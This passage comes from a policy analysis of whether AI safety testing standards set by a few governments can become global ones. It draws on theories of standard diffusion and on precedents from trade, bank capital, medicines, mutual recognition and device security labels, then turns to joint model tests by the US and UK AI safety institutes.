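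One of Drezner's cases shows that bilateral agreements can also undo a wider one. In 2001, after a campaign by groups such as Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières, WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, which allowed public health exceptions to patent rules. The United States then signed a series of bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent protection than the WTO required. This case is stronger evidence for the critics than anything from the World Internet Conference. It also shows that countries can come under the same duties without willingly consenting to them.

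In her reply to Drezner, also in Cato Unbound (2007), the governance scholar Ann Florini said that he "badly overstates his case" by treating companies, civil society and smaller states as unimportant. Drezner examined only four policy areas in depth, and himself called one of them, the patent rules, potentially deviant. His theory can also become circular, because anyone who measures adjustment costs only after negotiations fail can explain any failure by saying that the costs were too high. For AI, a fair test would estimate the costs to each government before it decides.

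### Admitting members one at a time

Drezner's theory concerns who can make a standard spread, but the order in which countries join may also matter. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observed that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. They argued that starting small can be a rational strategy because it can produce deeper cooperation than starting with everyone, meaning an agreement that does more to change what its members do.

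For example, suppose five countries want an AI safety test with a strictness of 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2, and decide by majority vote. If all five found the agreement together, they settle on 5, the middle position. If the three that want the strictest tests begin alone, they settle on 8. The other two can then accept a test at 8 or stay outside. They will join if the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of a stricter test than they wanted.

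The order of entry does not protect the strict test by itself. Once all five countries are members, three of them would prefer a test weaker than 8, and a simple majority could bring it back down to 5. The founders can prevent this by requiring four votes out of five for any change. They can also wait to admit the reluctant countries until those countries want a stricter test, perhaps because their companies already follow it to sell abroad.

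This is the best theoretical case for beginning with a bilateral arrangement. On this view, the founders temporarily exclude other countries so that the most reluctant can't weaken the first draft. The argument depends on those countries being able to join later. It also works better when the founders want high standards, because two governments that want weak ones could use the same method to lock them in.

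Gilligan (2004) replied that agreements do not always have to trade breadth for depth. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies. When the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, its members accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main ones. According to Gilligan, the trade-off arises when all members must set their policies at the same level. If an agreement can give countries different obligations, a reluctant member need not weaken the obligations of the others.

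If countries had to agree on a single threshold for releasing AI models (level 5 on the scale of alignment), each additional country might vote for a weaker rule. A common test method (level 3) would let each country set its own threshold, so more governments could take part without lowering anyone's protection.

There is evidence that large memberships can make agreements shallower. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO, both of which decide by consensus. Both did most to increase trade when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank and eventually became statistically insignificant. Later members may have differed from the founders, so the number of members alone may not explain the decline. Still, the result suggests that a deep agreement between two countries may not stay deep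 once many others have joined.

### A worked example with three blocs

An invented example combines the theories. Blocs A, B and C have AI markets worth 40, 30 and 30. A and B share a testing standard, so a developer that passes one test can sell in both. If C adopts the standard, its developers gain access to markets worth a combined 70. C must also pay the costs of adapting, such as training testers and changing its laws.

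If adapting costs 50, C gains 20 and joins. If it costs 90, C would lose 20 and stays out. Access to A's market alone is worth only 40, so even at the lower cost C joins only because of the bilateral agreement between A and B.

Suppose the cost is 90 and A and B invite C to help draft the standard. C adds tests in its own language and drops a requirement that its laboratories cannot meet, which cuts its cost to 60. C now gains 10 by joining, so it joins. A and B each gain access to C's market, worth 30, so all three blocs benefit from wider participation as long as the changes cost A and B less than 30 each. If the changes would cost them more than that, perhaps because C wants to remove the most demanding test, A and B would do better to leave C out.

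C's decision also affects countries that have not yet decided. Suppose a fourth bloc, D, also faces a cost of 90. When only A and B use the standard, D would gain 70 by joining, so it stays out. Once C has joined, D would gain 100, so it joins too. Defenders of bilateral arrangements mean this kind of chain when they say that others will follow.

Now add a rival bloc with a market of 100, whose standard would cost C 60 to adopt.

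| C's choice | Gain | Cost of adapting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B's standard, low cost | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| A and B's standard, high cost | 70 | 90 | −20 |
| A and B's standard, with a seat in drafting | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| The rival's standard | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Both standards, with a seat in drafting A and B's | 170 | 120 | 50 |
| Both standards, high cost and no seat | 170 | 150 | 20 |

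If the standards conflict, C can follow only one and chooses the rival's. A seat in drafting is no longer enough to win C over, and A and B would have to bring C's cost below 30 to compete. If the standards don't conflict, C does best by following both with a seat in drafting, for a net gain of 50. Without the seat, following both is worth only 20, so C adopts the rival's standard alone.

A crosswalk between the two standards could lower C's costs, as a seat in the drafting would. If it let C reuse documents and test results worth 30, the cost of following both standards would fall from 150 to 120, even though C had no part in drafting either. Wider participation and technical compatibility can therefore partly replace each other, but only the seat lets C influence what the tests are for.

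The example covers only access to markets. C also has less reason to adopt A and B's tests if it benefits from them anyway, for instance because a developer fixes a dangerous fault before selling the same model everywhere.

### The debate on centralised AI governance

Cihon and colleagues ask whether a single international institution should govern AI. They define fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules. By that definition, every new bilateral agreement adds to fragmentation, even if its standards are fully compatible with everyone else's.

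A central institution could be more powerful than many small ones. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has no comparable central institution, and it has produced contradictory policies. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which created a problem for climate policy because they are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to agree on an amendment to fix this.

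Centralisation also helps small ministries and charities take part, because they can send someone to one negotiation more easily than to ten. This counts against a web of bilateral arrangements even if the countries in each one are willing to listen to outsiders, because anyone who wants to be heard has to follow them all.

The main argument against a central body is that it would be too slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs under the GATT. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If an AI standard also took eleven years, the models it was written to test would no longer be in use.

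A central institution can also fail in ways that a patchwork of institutions cannot. Companies that want weaker rules need to lobby only one body, and if that body is ineffective, it may block better attempts. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body that nobody can replace "a fate worse than fragmentation". But a patchwork does not guarantee fairness either, because powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum.

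Forum shopping, or moving an issue to a different forum, can break a deadlock or let powerful countries bypass those that object. Campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked negotiation and obtained a ban through a separate process, the Ottawa Treaty. But the United States has led most of the successful moves, and developed countries moved patent rules between international organisations over the protests of developing ones. Bilateral AI agreements could likewise be used in either way.

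Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to last for the time being and recommended neither extreme. They proposed that researchers monitor whether institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions take steps to complement each other, and whether together they fill gaps. They also discussed a "critical mass" approach, in which powerful states can accept separate parts of an agreement without accepting the whole. A cyber test that any country may join without having to accept common release thresholds would fit this description.

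They wrote in 2020, before any AI safety institute existed. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found many frameworks but only a few states that took part continuously in the most important ones. This weakens the hope that a patchwork of frameworks will become inclusive if left to organise itself, though it does not show that their rules conflict.

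### What the theories predict for three pairs

The United States and the United Kingdom should find it easy to agree on test methods, because their institutes have similar aims and neither government has much to give up. But the British market is too small to add much to American bargaining power, so in Drezner's theory their agreement becomes global only if the European Union and China accept it or do not care. If they object, it becomes one of several rival standards, or an American-led standard with British support.

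The US and UK would have better prospects under Downs and colleagues' theory, in which like-minded founders can set a demanding standard and then admit others. But the Network began with ten members seven months after the US-UK memorandum, before the two institutes had agreed on a method that newcomers could accept or reject. Its record is therefore a weak test of the theory.

The United States and China have the market power to spread almost any standard they agree on, although the European Union could still resist. Their disagreement makes sham or rival standards more likely. The undefined "minimum guardrails" of November 2026 resemble a sham standard, and each side has enough partners to build a rival one. The incident channel has a better chance because neither country has an AI alert system to replace. Adopting it should therefore require little adjustment, though sharing information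 with a rival has its own drawbacks. The two countries would be poor founders of a wider testing agreement if, as seems likely, they could agree only on something weak.

Drezner's theory originally centered on the United States and the European Union, and in 2007 an agreement between them would have come close to settling international standards. Now that China is a third power, such an agreement might produce a club standard that China and its partners resist. The US and EU are also unlikely to agree on what developers must do, because the EU already has an AI law and the US government opposes foreign regulation it considers burdensome, so the theory points to rival rules. Agreeing on how to measure a model's capabilities would be much easier, since each side could still decide what to do with the results. The EU's own rules may spread without an American agreement if companies choose to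 apply them worldwide (the "Brussels effect").

### What the theories leave out

All these predictions treat governments as the main actors. Drezner argues that companies and campaigners have only a marginal influence on outcomes, and Natorski agrees that states keep the final decisions on agendas, negotiations and implementation, even in processes described as "multi-stakeholder". AI testing fits this view poorly because governments usually need a developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release, and a few large developers could spread a test method by using it everywhere. Companies also choose which international discussions to take part in. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI firms joined an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give similar priority to UN discussions.

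The theories also assume that a standard stays the same for long enough to spread. In the worked example, C paid 50 once for a gain of 70. If A and B rewrote the test before C had received most of that gain, and C had to pay another 50, its total cost would be 100 and joining would have been a mistake. Frequent revision therefore makes outsiders more reluctant to adopt a standard, even when every new version is better. It also changes the value of a seat in drafting, because a country that had no part in the first version might care more about having a say in later ones.

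Almost all governments can sign a vague statement, such as that AI should be "safe" or "under human control", because it requires them to change nothing. Such statements also cannot conflict with one another. Counting signatures would make them look like a great success for inclusion. Drezner's category of sham standards partly covers such texts, but he attributes them to disagreement between powers. Governments may also write vaguely because nobody yet knows how to measure what they want. In that case, better testing methods could turn what looks like a sham today into a real standard.

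## Standards set by a few governments in trade, banking, medicines and devices

Theories differ on when outsiders will follow a standard they did not write, but records from older industries can help settle the question. The most detailed records cover trade in manufactured goods, where groups of governments have agreed on product rules for decades and customs offices recorded who sold what to whom before and after each agreement.

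### What a gravity model measures

Economists usually analyse such records with a gravity model. In its simplest form, the model predicts that trade between two countries increases with the size of their economies and decreases with the distance between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. If Brazil's economy doubled, this version would predict twice as much trade with Germany. Economists then check whether two countries trade more or less than predicted once an agreement takes effect.

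Trade may also have changed because of something else that happened at the same time as the agreement, such as a recession or the opening of a large factory. More careful studies therefore compare trade between the same two countries in the same industry before and after the agreement. They also remove whatever affected all of a country's exports, or all of its imports, in that industry and year. The results are coefficients on the logarithm of trade, so a coefficient of 0.2749 means that trade grew by a factor of e^0.2749, or about 1.32, which is a rise of 32%.

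### Agreements among rich countries

*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) applied this method to 28 OECD members and 14 developing countries between 1986 and 2001. The developing countries together accounted for over 80% of manufactured exports from outside the OECD. Chen and Mattoo matched each harmonisation directive and mutual recognition agreement among the 42 countries to the industries it affected. The directives came from the European Union and set health and safety requirements for products such as toys, machinery and lifts. China, for instance, counts as an excluded exporter of machine tools to Britain from 1995, because Britain and other EU members had put a machinery directive into effect at the end of 1994.

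The effect of a mutual recognition agreement has depended on its rules of origin, which are conditions on where a product was made. Under restrictive rules, only goods from the participating countries benefit. Without such restrictions, a company from a non-participating country, such as Brazil, can have its product tested once in one participating country and sell it in all of them.

| Agreement | Trade between members | Exports from excluded rich countries | Exports from excluded developing countries |
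|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional harmonisation directive | +32% | +34% | −16% |
| Mutual recognition with restrictive rules of origin | More than tenfold | −28% | −39% |
| Mutual recognition without them | +89% | More than doubled | Nearly tripled |

The first row matters most to the dispute about bilateral standards, because the same directive helped one group of outsiders and harmed another. Chen and Mattoo explain the difference by the kinds of cost companies face. Suppose a company in a rich country sells in six countries and pays 100 to redesign its product for each national standard. A common standard cuts this cost from 600 to 100. If the standard is also stricter and adds 150 to the company's running costs, the company still gains 350. A company in a poorer country might pay only 20 per redesign, so a common standard would save it only 100. If the stricter rule adds 300 to its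 running costs because it has to hire more workers for production and testing, it loses 200.

The pattern across importing countries fits this explanation. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands already had strict rules, and each directive increased their imports from excluded developing countries by 5%. In the other EU countries, which had to tighten their rules more, these imports fell by 22%. Imports from excluded rich countries rose by 57% in the first group and 27% in the second.

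The direction of these estimates deserves more trust than their size. A tenfold increase in trade is hard to believe as a general effect, and Chen and Mattoo suggest that it may reflect how little the countries traded in those industries beforehand. European countries were also integrating in other ways, such as liberalising transport, though the main pattern held after a check for such influences. Agreements were more likely where trade had grown slowly, which is evidence against the possibility that governments made them where trade was already growing. In the journal version, Chen and Mattoo (2008) wrote more cautiously that harmonisation "may reduce" the exports of excluded countries. The sample didn't include the poorest countries, so the study can't show how they fared.

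Pesticide limits on fruit also affected richer and poorer exporters differently. *Trade Barriers or Safety Standards?* covers the limits that 40 high-income importers imposed between 1996 and 2023. Each additional notification of a limit reduced exports from lower-middle-income countries by 0.61% but increased exports from richer ones. The importers set these limits without an agreement, so the result supports the explanation about the cost of compliance but isn't evidence about the effect of small groups as such.

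In an article on the EU-US trade talks that began in 2013, Mattoo proposed two ways to protect outsiders. The first was for the EU and the United States to generally prefer mutual recognition, without restrictive rules of origin. The second was that, where they did harmonise, they should start from the less strict of their two standards and tighten it only with evidence that it was inadequate. The second proposal suits trade better than safety, because a government may have good reasons to want the stricter rule before anyone can prove the weaker one has failed.

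AI agreements will face the same choice about origin if their members ever accept each other's test results. Suppose the United States and the United Kingdom accepted each other's cyber tests, but only for models developed in one of the two countries. A French developer would need two tests where its American and British competitors needed one. Without the restriction, the developer could take the British test and use the result in the United States, even though France was not part of the agreement.

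### Agreements between rich and poor countries

A developing country can also join an agreement and still have no say in the standard. The EU's agreement with Morocco, for example, commits the two sides to cooperate in "the use of Community rules", meaning the EU's rules. A Moroccan manufacturer of plastic food containers has to follow those rules anyway when it sells to France. If Morocco adopts them, manufacturers that sell only in Morocco or in the rest of Africa must follow them too.

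Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot (2012), in *North-South Standards Harmonization and International Trade*, examined 43 trade agreements between richer and developing countries from 1990 to 2006. By 2006, 21 of these agreements called for harmonised technical regulations. Six of those 21 promoted only regional standards, mostly the EU's, and 12 promoted international ones.

The revised 2015 version found that when a developing country harmonised its rules with a Northern partner, its exports to other developing countries fell by about 20%, as much as they would have under a 10% export tax. Its exports to the Northern partner fell by about 18% if the agreement promoted regional standards, but rose by about 68% if it promoted international ones. The 2012 version put these last two effects at a 23% fall and a 38% rise, so their direction is more certain than their size.

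Exports to other developing countries fall because a factory rarely runs separate production lines for separate markets. Once it meets the EU's rules, all its products become more expensive, including those for buyers who don't require the extra quality. The fall in exports to the North is more surprising. The economists suggest that a regional standard keeps other developing countries' products out of the partner's home market, which makes it more profitable for local companies to sell at home.

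These results favour standards with wider participation, since a country that adopts an international standard can use it in more places. But international standards are also usually less strict, so wider participation may not have caused the benefit. The results also do not show whether people were better off, since stricter rules may have protected Moroccans' health even as they reduced Moroccan exports. International standards can also be too strict. The East African Community based its dairy rules on the international food code, the Codex Alimentarius, and the requirements were so tight that they largely stifled regional dairy trade.

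Recent US trade deals focus on getting partners to recognise American standards for vehicles, medicines and food, while the EU's agreements with India and the South American bloc Mercosur emphasise mutual recognition and international standards. According to the Baltic Exchange, a London shipping organisation, the UN's trade body UNCTAD warns that this could lead to a "bifurcated global trade system", in which exporters from developing countries must meet several incompatible sets of rules.

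### Bank capital, from two countries to more than a hundred

Trade figures show average effects but not why a particular government followed others' standards. Banking provides the clearest case of a bilateral agreement that became a global standard. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners lose before its depositors or the taxpayer lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but reduces its owners' returns, so a country that requires more than others do puts its banks at a disadvantage abroad.

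After Latin American governments stopped repaying their debts in 1982, the US Congress told regulators to make American banks hold more capital and to press other countries to do the same. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from 12 mostly rich countries, was the natural place to negotiate, but talks there moved slowly. In January 1987 the three US banking regulators and the Bank of England made their own joint proposal. Japan, whose banks held much less capital, reached an agreement with them later that year. The Basel Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988, only 18 months after the bilateral proposal.

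The accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets by the end of 1992. A loan of $100 million to a company counted in full, so a bank needed $8 million of capital to back it. A loan to the government of an OECD country counted as zero.

By the end of the 1990s more than a hundred countries had adopted some version of the accord, although only 12 had taken part in drafting it. Foreign banks wanted to operate in New York and London, where supervisors now looked at their capital, and lenders came to treat the 8% ratio as a sign of soundness. Countries may also have responded to one another's decisions. In Matschke's model of bank regulation, a small country may stay out of a common arrangement only because the other small countries have, even if all of them would gain by joining together. The first few countries to follow can therefore influence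 the others more than their size suggests.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, dispute that the accord solved a shared problem. They argue that the countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping the status quo. Before 1987 Japan could refuse a common standard without penalty, but once the two largest financial centres were ready to act together, its banks might have lost access to both if it refused. Oatley and Nabors trace the American proposal to domestic politics. Congress wanted safer banks after the debt crisis, and the banks did not want to lose business to foreign rivals. An international rule moved part of the cost to those rivals, especially the Japanese banks that had captured over a third of international lending.

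It is less certain that the cost moved. The finance scholar John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders in Japanese banks made large gains around the main events that led to the accord, while shareholders in other countries' banks broke even. Japan had won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of their capital. This made the standard easy to meet while the Tokyo stock market was rising and much harder after it crashed. Investors may have judged in 1988 that Japan had got a good deal. That would weaken Oatley and Nabors's account of who paid, but not of how the United States obtained agreement.

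Countries outside the OECD had no such chance to bargain. Under the accord, a long-term loan of $100 million to a bank in an OECD country required $1.6 million of capital, while the same loan to a bank elsewhere required $8 million. This made it more expensive to lend to banks outside the OECD, regardless of how safe the borrowing bank was.

The Basel Committee admitted Brazil, China, India and other large emerging economies only in 2009, 21 years after its first accord and after a financial crisis that had begun in the founding members' banks. By then it had also written a second version, Basel II. Conflict over who benefits continued after membership widened. Lall (2014) describes intense battles over Basel II and its successor, Basel III, between large international banks, smaller regional lenders in rich countries and financial institutions from emerging markets.

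The accord reached level 5 on the scale of alignment because countries shared a pass mark. But it did not fully reach level 3, since national supervisors could define capital differently. A Japanese bank and a British bank could both report a capital ratio of 8% and have quite different protection against losses.

### Medicines and the late opening of the ICH

The founders of the medicines guidelines had similar market power but used less pressure. In April 1990, regulators and drug industry associations from the European Community, Japan and the United States met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH). Each region had its own rules for testing a medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness, so companies repeated long and expensive studies, some on animals or patients, to satisfy all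 three.

The ICH writes guidelines on test methods and documents. One of the first, from 1993, describes how to test how long a medicine keeps. In 2000 its founders agreed on the Common Technical Document, a standard arrangement for the data in an application to sell a medicine. The document's first part still differs by region, and each regulator still decides alone whether to approve the medicine. The ICH therefore aligned methods (level 3) but not thresholds.

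Regulators elsewhere began to follow the guidelines long before they could vote on them. Most new medicines came from companies in the three regions, so other regulators received applications in the ICH format anyway, and manufacturers in countries such as India needed to meet the guidelines to export. A country is somewhat more likely to adopt a foreign rule once its exporters comply with it. The World Health Organization, an observer at the ICH, published concerns in 2002 that stricter requirements might drive local producers of cheap medicines out of business without making patients safer.

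The ICH overlooked hot, humid climates in its 1993 guideline on the shelf life of medicines. The guideline called for long-term storage tests at 25°C and 60% humidity, which suits the climates of Europe, Japan and the United States. A tablet that lasts for two years in Brussels may not last that long in Jakarta. In 2003 the ICH added a guideline for hot countries, with tests at 30°C and 65% humidity. Southeast Asian countries decided that this was still too mild for their climate and chose 75% humidity. In 2006 the ICH withdrew its guideline for hot countries and left the matter to the regions and the World Health Organization. On this point, governments outside the drafting group wrote a standard better suited to their own conditions, rather than adopting or obstructing the ICH's.

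In October 2015, 25 years after it began, the ICH became an association under Swiss law and opened its membership. Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016, and China and Singapore in 2017. To join, a regulator must already have implemented three of the main guidelines, including the one on shelf life. New members can therefore vote on later guidelines, but only after accepting the founders' most basic ones. This resembles the theory that a demanding group should admit others one at a time. The ICH now has more than 20 members, and a draft revision of the shelf-life guideline in April 2025 included test conditions for hot and humid climates.

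The ICH also shows that an organisation can give companies a larger role than most governments. For its first 25 years, the drug industry's associations were full parties alongside the three founding regulators, while the governments of most of the world's patients were not. Industry supplied data and laboratories that the regulators needed. It also stood to benefit from requirements that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, and no patients' organisation took part as an equal party that could object.

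### The US-EU mutual recognition agreement of 1998

Even when countries share test methods, companies still have to pay for testing twice. In a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, over 90% of the problems with certification abroad involved procedures, and few involved being unable to meet the foreign standard. Mutual recognition deals with this directly. *Harmonization and mutual recognition* (Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha, 2012), a preliminary analysis of 80 regional trade agreements, found that mutual recognition increased trade more than harmonisation did, and that the effect came from countries accepting each other's conformity assessments. *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* found increases in both the value of exports and the number of exporting companies under the EU's own agreements.

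The United States and the EU signed their agreement in May 1998, and it came into force that December. It covered six sectors. Each side kept its own rules but promised to accept the results of tests done by the other side's laboratories. A laboratory in Munich, for example, could test a product against American requirements for sale in the United States.

| Sector | What the two sides agreed to accept | What happened |
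|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Test results and certificates | Worked after a transition of two years |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Test results and certificates | Worked after the same transition |
| Recreational boats | Certificates | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Test results and certificates | Never worked; the EU later suspended this part |
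| Medical devices | Certain evaluations and inspection reports | Never fully came into operation |
| Medicines | Inspections of factories | Stalled for over 15 years, then worked in a revised form |

Differences between the regulators and between the products can explain why some of the six parts worked and others did not. The same two governments signed all six on the same day, which rules out trust between the countries and the size of their markets as explanations. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications equipment, was already moving towards private certification. Its tests measure physical quantities such as the strength of a radio signal, and a competent laboratory should get the same reading on either side of the Atlantic.

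A different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, regulates electrical safety in American workplaces. It insisted on approving each testing laboratory itself rather than letting the European authorities choose them. The Europeans also had little to offer in return, because the EU already let manufacturers declare most electrical products safe themselves. American manufacturers therefore gained almost nothing from the agreement, and European manufacturers still needed a laboratory that the American agency had approved.

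Mutual recognition of medicine factory inspections failed at first because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to establish that each EU country's inspectors were as good as its own. The transition period ended in 2001 with these assessments far from complete. They resumed after Congress gave the FDA clearer authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections. The regulators built trust by watching each other work, and from 2014 American officials observed EU countries' audits of each other's inspectors. The FDA recognised eight countries' inspectors in November 2017 and those of the last remaining EU country in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed.

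The evidence on outsiders is mixed. Chen and Mattoo list this agreement among those without restrictive rules of origin, so a Korean company could use a European laboratory's certificate for the American market. They estimate that such agreements increased outsiders' exports. But a 2006 study by Alberto Amurgo-Pacheco, cited by Disdier and colleagues, found that US-EU recognition in pharmaceuticals harmed the exports of both rich and poor outsiders between 1990 and 2004. That finding is hard to interpret because the part of the agreement on medicines was not yet working.

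No third country joined the 1998 agreement, and the EU and the United States each negotiated separate agreements with other partners, such as Canada and Japan. The 1998 agreement therefore aligned two large markets at level 4 in some sectors but did not produce an international standard.

### Security labels for connected devices

Labels for internet-connected devices, such as cameras, door locks and baby monitors, followed a different order, with a shared standard coming before the bilateral agreements. In 2018 the British government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for securing such devices. In the first three, it told manufacturers to stop using the same default password on every device, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software up to date. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members are mostly companies and come from well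 beyond Europe, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and into the European standard EN 303 645 in June 2020.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a labelling scheme in October 2020 that drew on the ETSI standard. A device can earn one of four levels. The lowest covers basics such as passwords and updates, and the highest requires an independent laboratory to try to hack the device. The scheme is voluntary for most products, but Singapore made the lowest level compulsory for home wireless routers.

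| Date | Partner | What the two sides recognise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Finland | The Finnish label counts as Singapore's level 3, and the reverse |
| October 2022 | Germany | The German label counts as Singapore's level 2, and the reverse |
| From January 2025 | South Korea | Corresponding levels of the two countries' schemes |

A Finnish company whose thermostat carries the Finnish label can get Singapore's level 3 label without being tested again. Singapore reached its first two agreements of this kind within about two years of launching its scheme, whereas the recognition of medicine inspectors took 21 years. One reason is that the labelling schemes tested for largely the same things. An incorrect label on a thermostat also does less harm than a contaminated medicine, so the agencies took less risk by trusting each other early.

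These agreements had a weakness that separate AI agreements would share. Singapore treats Germany's label as level 2 and Finland's as level 3, but a buyer in Germany cannot tell from this how much assurance the Finnish label provides. Singapore responded by proposing an international standard for labelling schemes, and it led the work on what became ISO/IEC 27404, published in 2025. The standard gives any country a common framework for designing a label, and countries without an agreement with Singapore could help draft it through their national standards bodies.

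The international standard came seven years after the British code. Neither Britain nor Singapore could have forced anyone to follow, so this case is the best evidence of the four that a small country can spread a standard by making it cheap and useful. Alignment is still incomplete. The United States based its plans for a label on criteria from its own standards agency, NIST. Even in Europe, where the standard began, the EU wrote a further set of standards, EN 18031, for security requirements that became compulsory for wireless devices in August 2025. Following EN 303 645 therefore gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity under those rules.

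### Conditions the cases share

| Case | First drafters | How far it spread | When outsiders could help to draft | Highest level of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | US and UK, then 12 countries | Over 100 countries within about a decade | After 21 years | 5, with differences in measurement |
| Medicines | EU, Japan and US, with the drug industry | Widely, before membership opened | After 25 years | 3 |
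| US-EU recognition | US and EU | No further than the two parties | Never | 4, in some sectors |
| Device labels | UK, then ETSI | Several national schemes and an international standard | From the ETSI stage for companies, and from the ISO stage for most states | 4, between pairs |

Market power helped the bank and medicine standards spread, but it was not enough in the US-EU agreement, where both sides had plenty of it. Singapore's device labels began without much. Market power seems mainly to affect how fast a standard spreads and who bears the burden of adopting it. The Basel founders obtained a global standard within a few years partly because other countries' banks needed access to New York and London. Singapore had to offer its partners a scheme that placed little burden on them.

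The thing being tested had to stay the same long enough for the result to remain useful. A radio transmitter or a pill that passes a test in March is still the same product in September. Software updates change connected devices more often, so Singapore limits each label to three years. Bank capital changes daily, but the formula for measuring it stayed in place, with amendments, until the Basel Committee replaced it in 2004.

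The success of the 1998 agreement depended mostly on existing regulators. Although two governments had signed it, recognition worked only where the responsible agency was willing to let somebody else do the testing. In those cases, it worked within two years. In banking and medicines, the officials who drafted the standards also applied them at home. They could refuse a licence or keep a product off the market, so companies had a strong reason to cooperate.

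The first standards spread even though membership opened late, which counts against the claim that countries will reject standards they did not help write. But the delay did affect the standards' content. The high capital charge for loans to banks outside the OECD and the storage tests for temperate climates both lasted for years while the affected countries had no vote.

These cases are a biased sample. Basel and the ICH are well known because they succeeded, whereas a standard that two governments drafted and everyone else ignored leaves little to study. The failed parts of the US-EU agreement are an exception, since they belong to a treaty that partly worked. Chen and Mattoo's data are less biased because they include every directive and recognition agreement among their 42 countries, but they still cover only agreements that governments concluded. The four cases can show that a small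 group can sometimes set a global standard, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Which conditions AI meets

Market power is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. A handful of companies in the United States and China develop the most capable models, so the two governments could together regulate almost every leading developer. But controlling access to customers gives governments less leverage than it did in banking. A foreign bank needs a licence to open a branch in New York, whereas people almost anywhere can download a published model without its developer asking a regulator for permission.

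AI models are much less stable than tablets or radios. A developer can change a model's behaviour with an update or new safeguards, and the result of a cyber test depends heavily on the computing budget, which keeps growing. A certificate for one version may therefore mean little a few months later. The Basel formula lasted 16 years, while the American and British institutes replaced separate sets of hacking challenges with a shared simulated network in 19 months. An AI standard could still fix the procedure, such as how testers choose tasks and report their settings, and leave the tasks open to revision. The ICH similarly standardised how applications are arranged without deciding which medicines were good enough.

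The two countries that signed the first memorandum largely lack AI regulators. CAISI and UK AISI test models by agreement with developers, and neither can keep a model off the market. They resemble the laboratories in the 1998 agreement more than they resemble the FDA. They can share methods more easily because neither has a legal power to protect, but a common method has less effect when no authority has to act on the result. American and European officials learned to rely on each other's medicine inspections by observing each other's audits, and joint tests give the institutes a similar opportunity.

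Governments in a bilateral agreement can choose to admit others later, but the published texts contain no procedure for a third country to join and vote on the agreement's methods. If AI followed the Basel Committee's timetable, governments left out of the 2024 memorandum would get a seat in 2045. Bilateral agreements could easily copy the ICH's entry rule, which gives a country a vote on new test methods once it has put the basic ones into practice. Such a rule favours countries that can already afford to run the tests, so poorer governments would need access to computing power and trained staff before it was of much use to them.

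## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

Older industries provide only indirect evidence of how an AI standard might spread. Joint tests are closer to an experiment, because governments examine the same model and can check whether they get the same result. Government institutes have published at least six joint tests since November 2024. The American and British institutes ran three by themselves, most recently the test of Kimi K3, and members of the Network ran the other three.

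### The American and British tests of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI first tested a model together in 2024, when the American company Anthropic gave them access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as "separate but complementary tests".

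The institutes chose the same three models for comparison, used the same basic design for letting a model work with software tools, and calculated uncertainty in the same way (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They also discussed each other's methods and findings, but each institute set its own tasks.

On the American set of 40 hacking challenges, the new Sonnet solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%. This difference of one challenge means very little, because with only 40 challenges the standard error of a score like Sonnet's is about seven percentage points. On the British set, Sonnet solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level tasks and the best comparison model 29%. A month later the pattern reversed for o1, which did better than the comparison models on the American set and worse on the British one.

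Outsiders could check only part of this work. The British institute did not publish its biology findings, and it kept most of its hacking challenges private. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a model may have seen published questions during its training, and some biology results could help people who want to do harm. But a third country cannot repeat a private test, so it has to trust the institutes or design its own tests.

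The institutes also warned against reading their results as a judgement on whether Sonnet was safe to release. They noted that definitions of a harmful request differ between places, including between the United States and the United Kingdom. These first tests therefore aligned the subjects and some of the procedure, but not the tasks or the thresholds.

### The Network's three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
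|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking, all unnamed |
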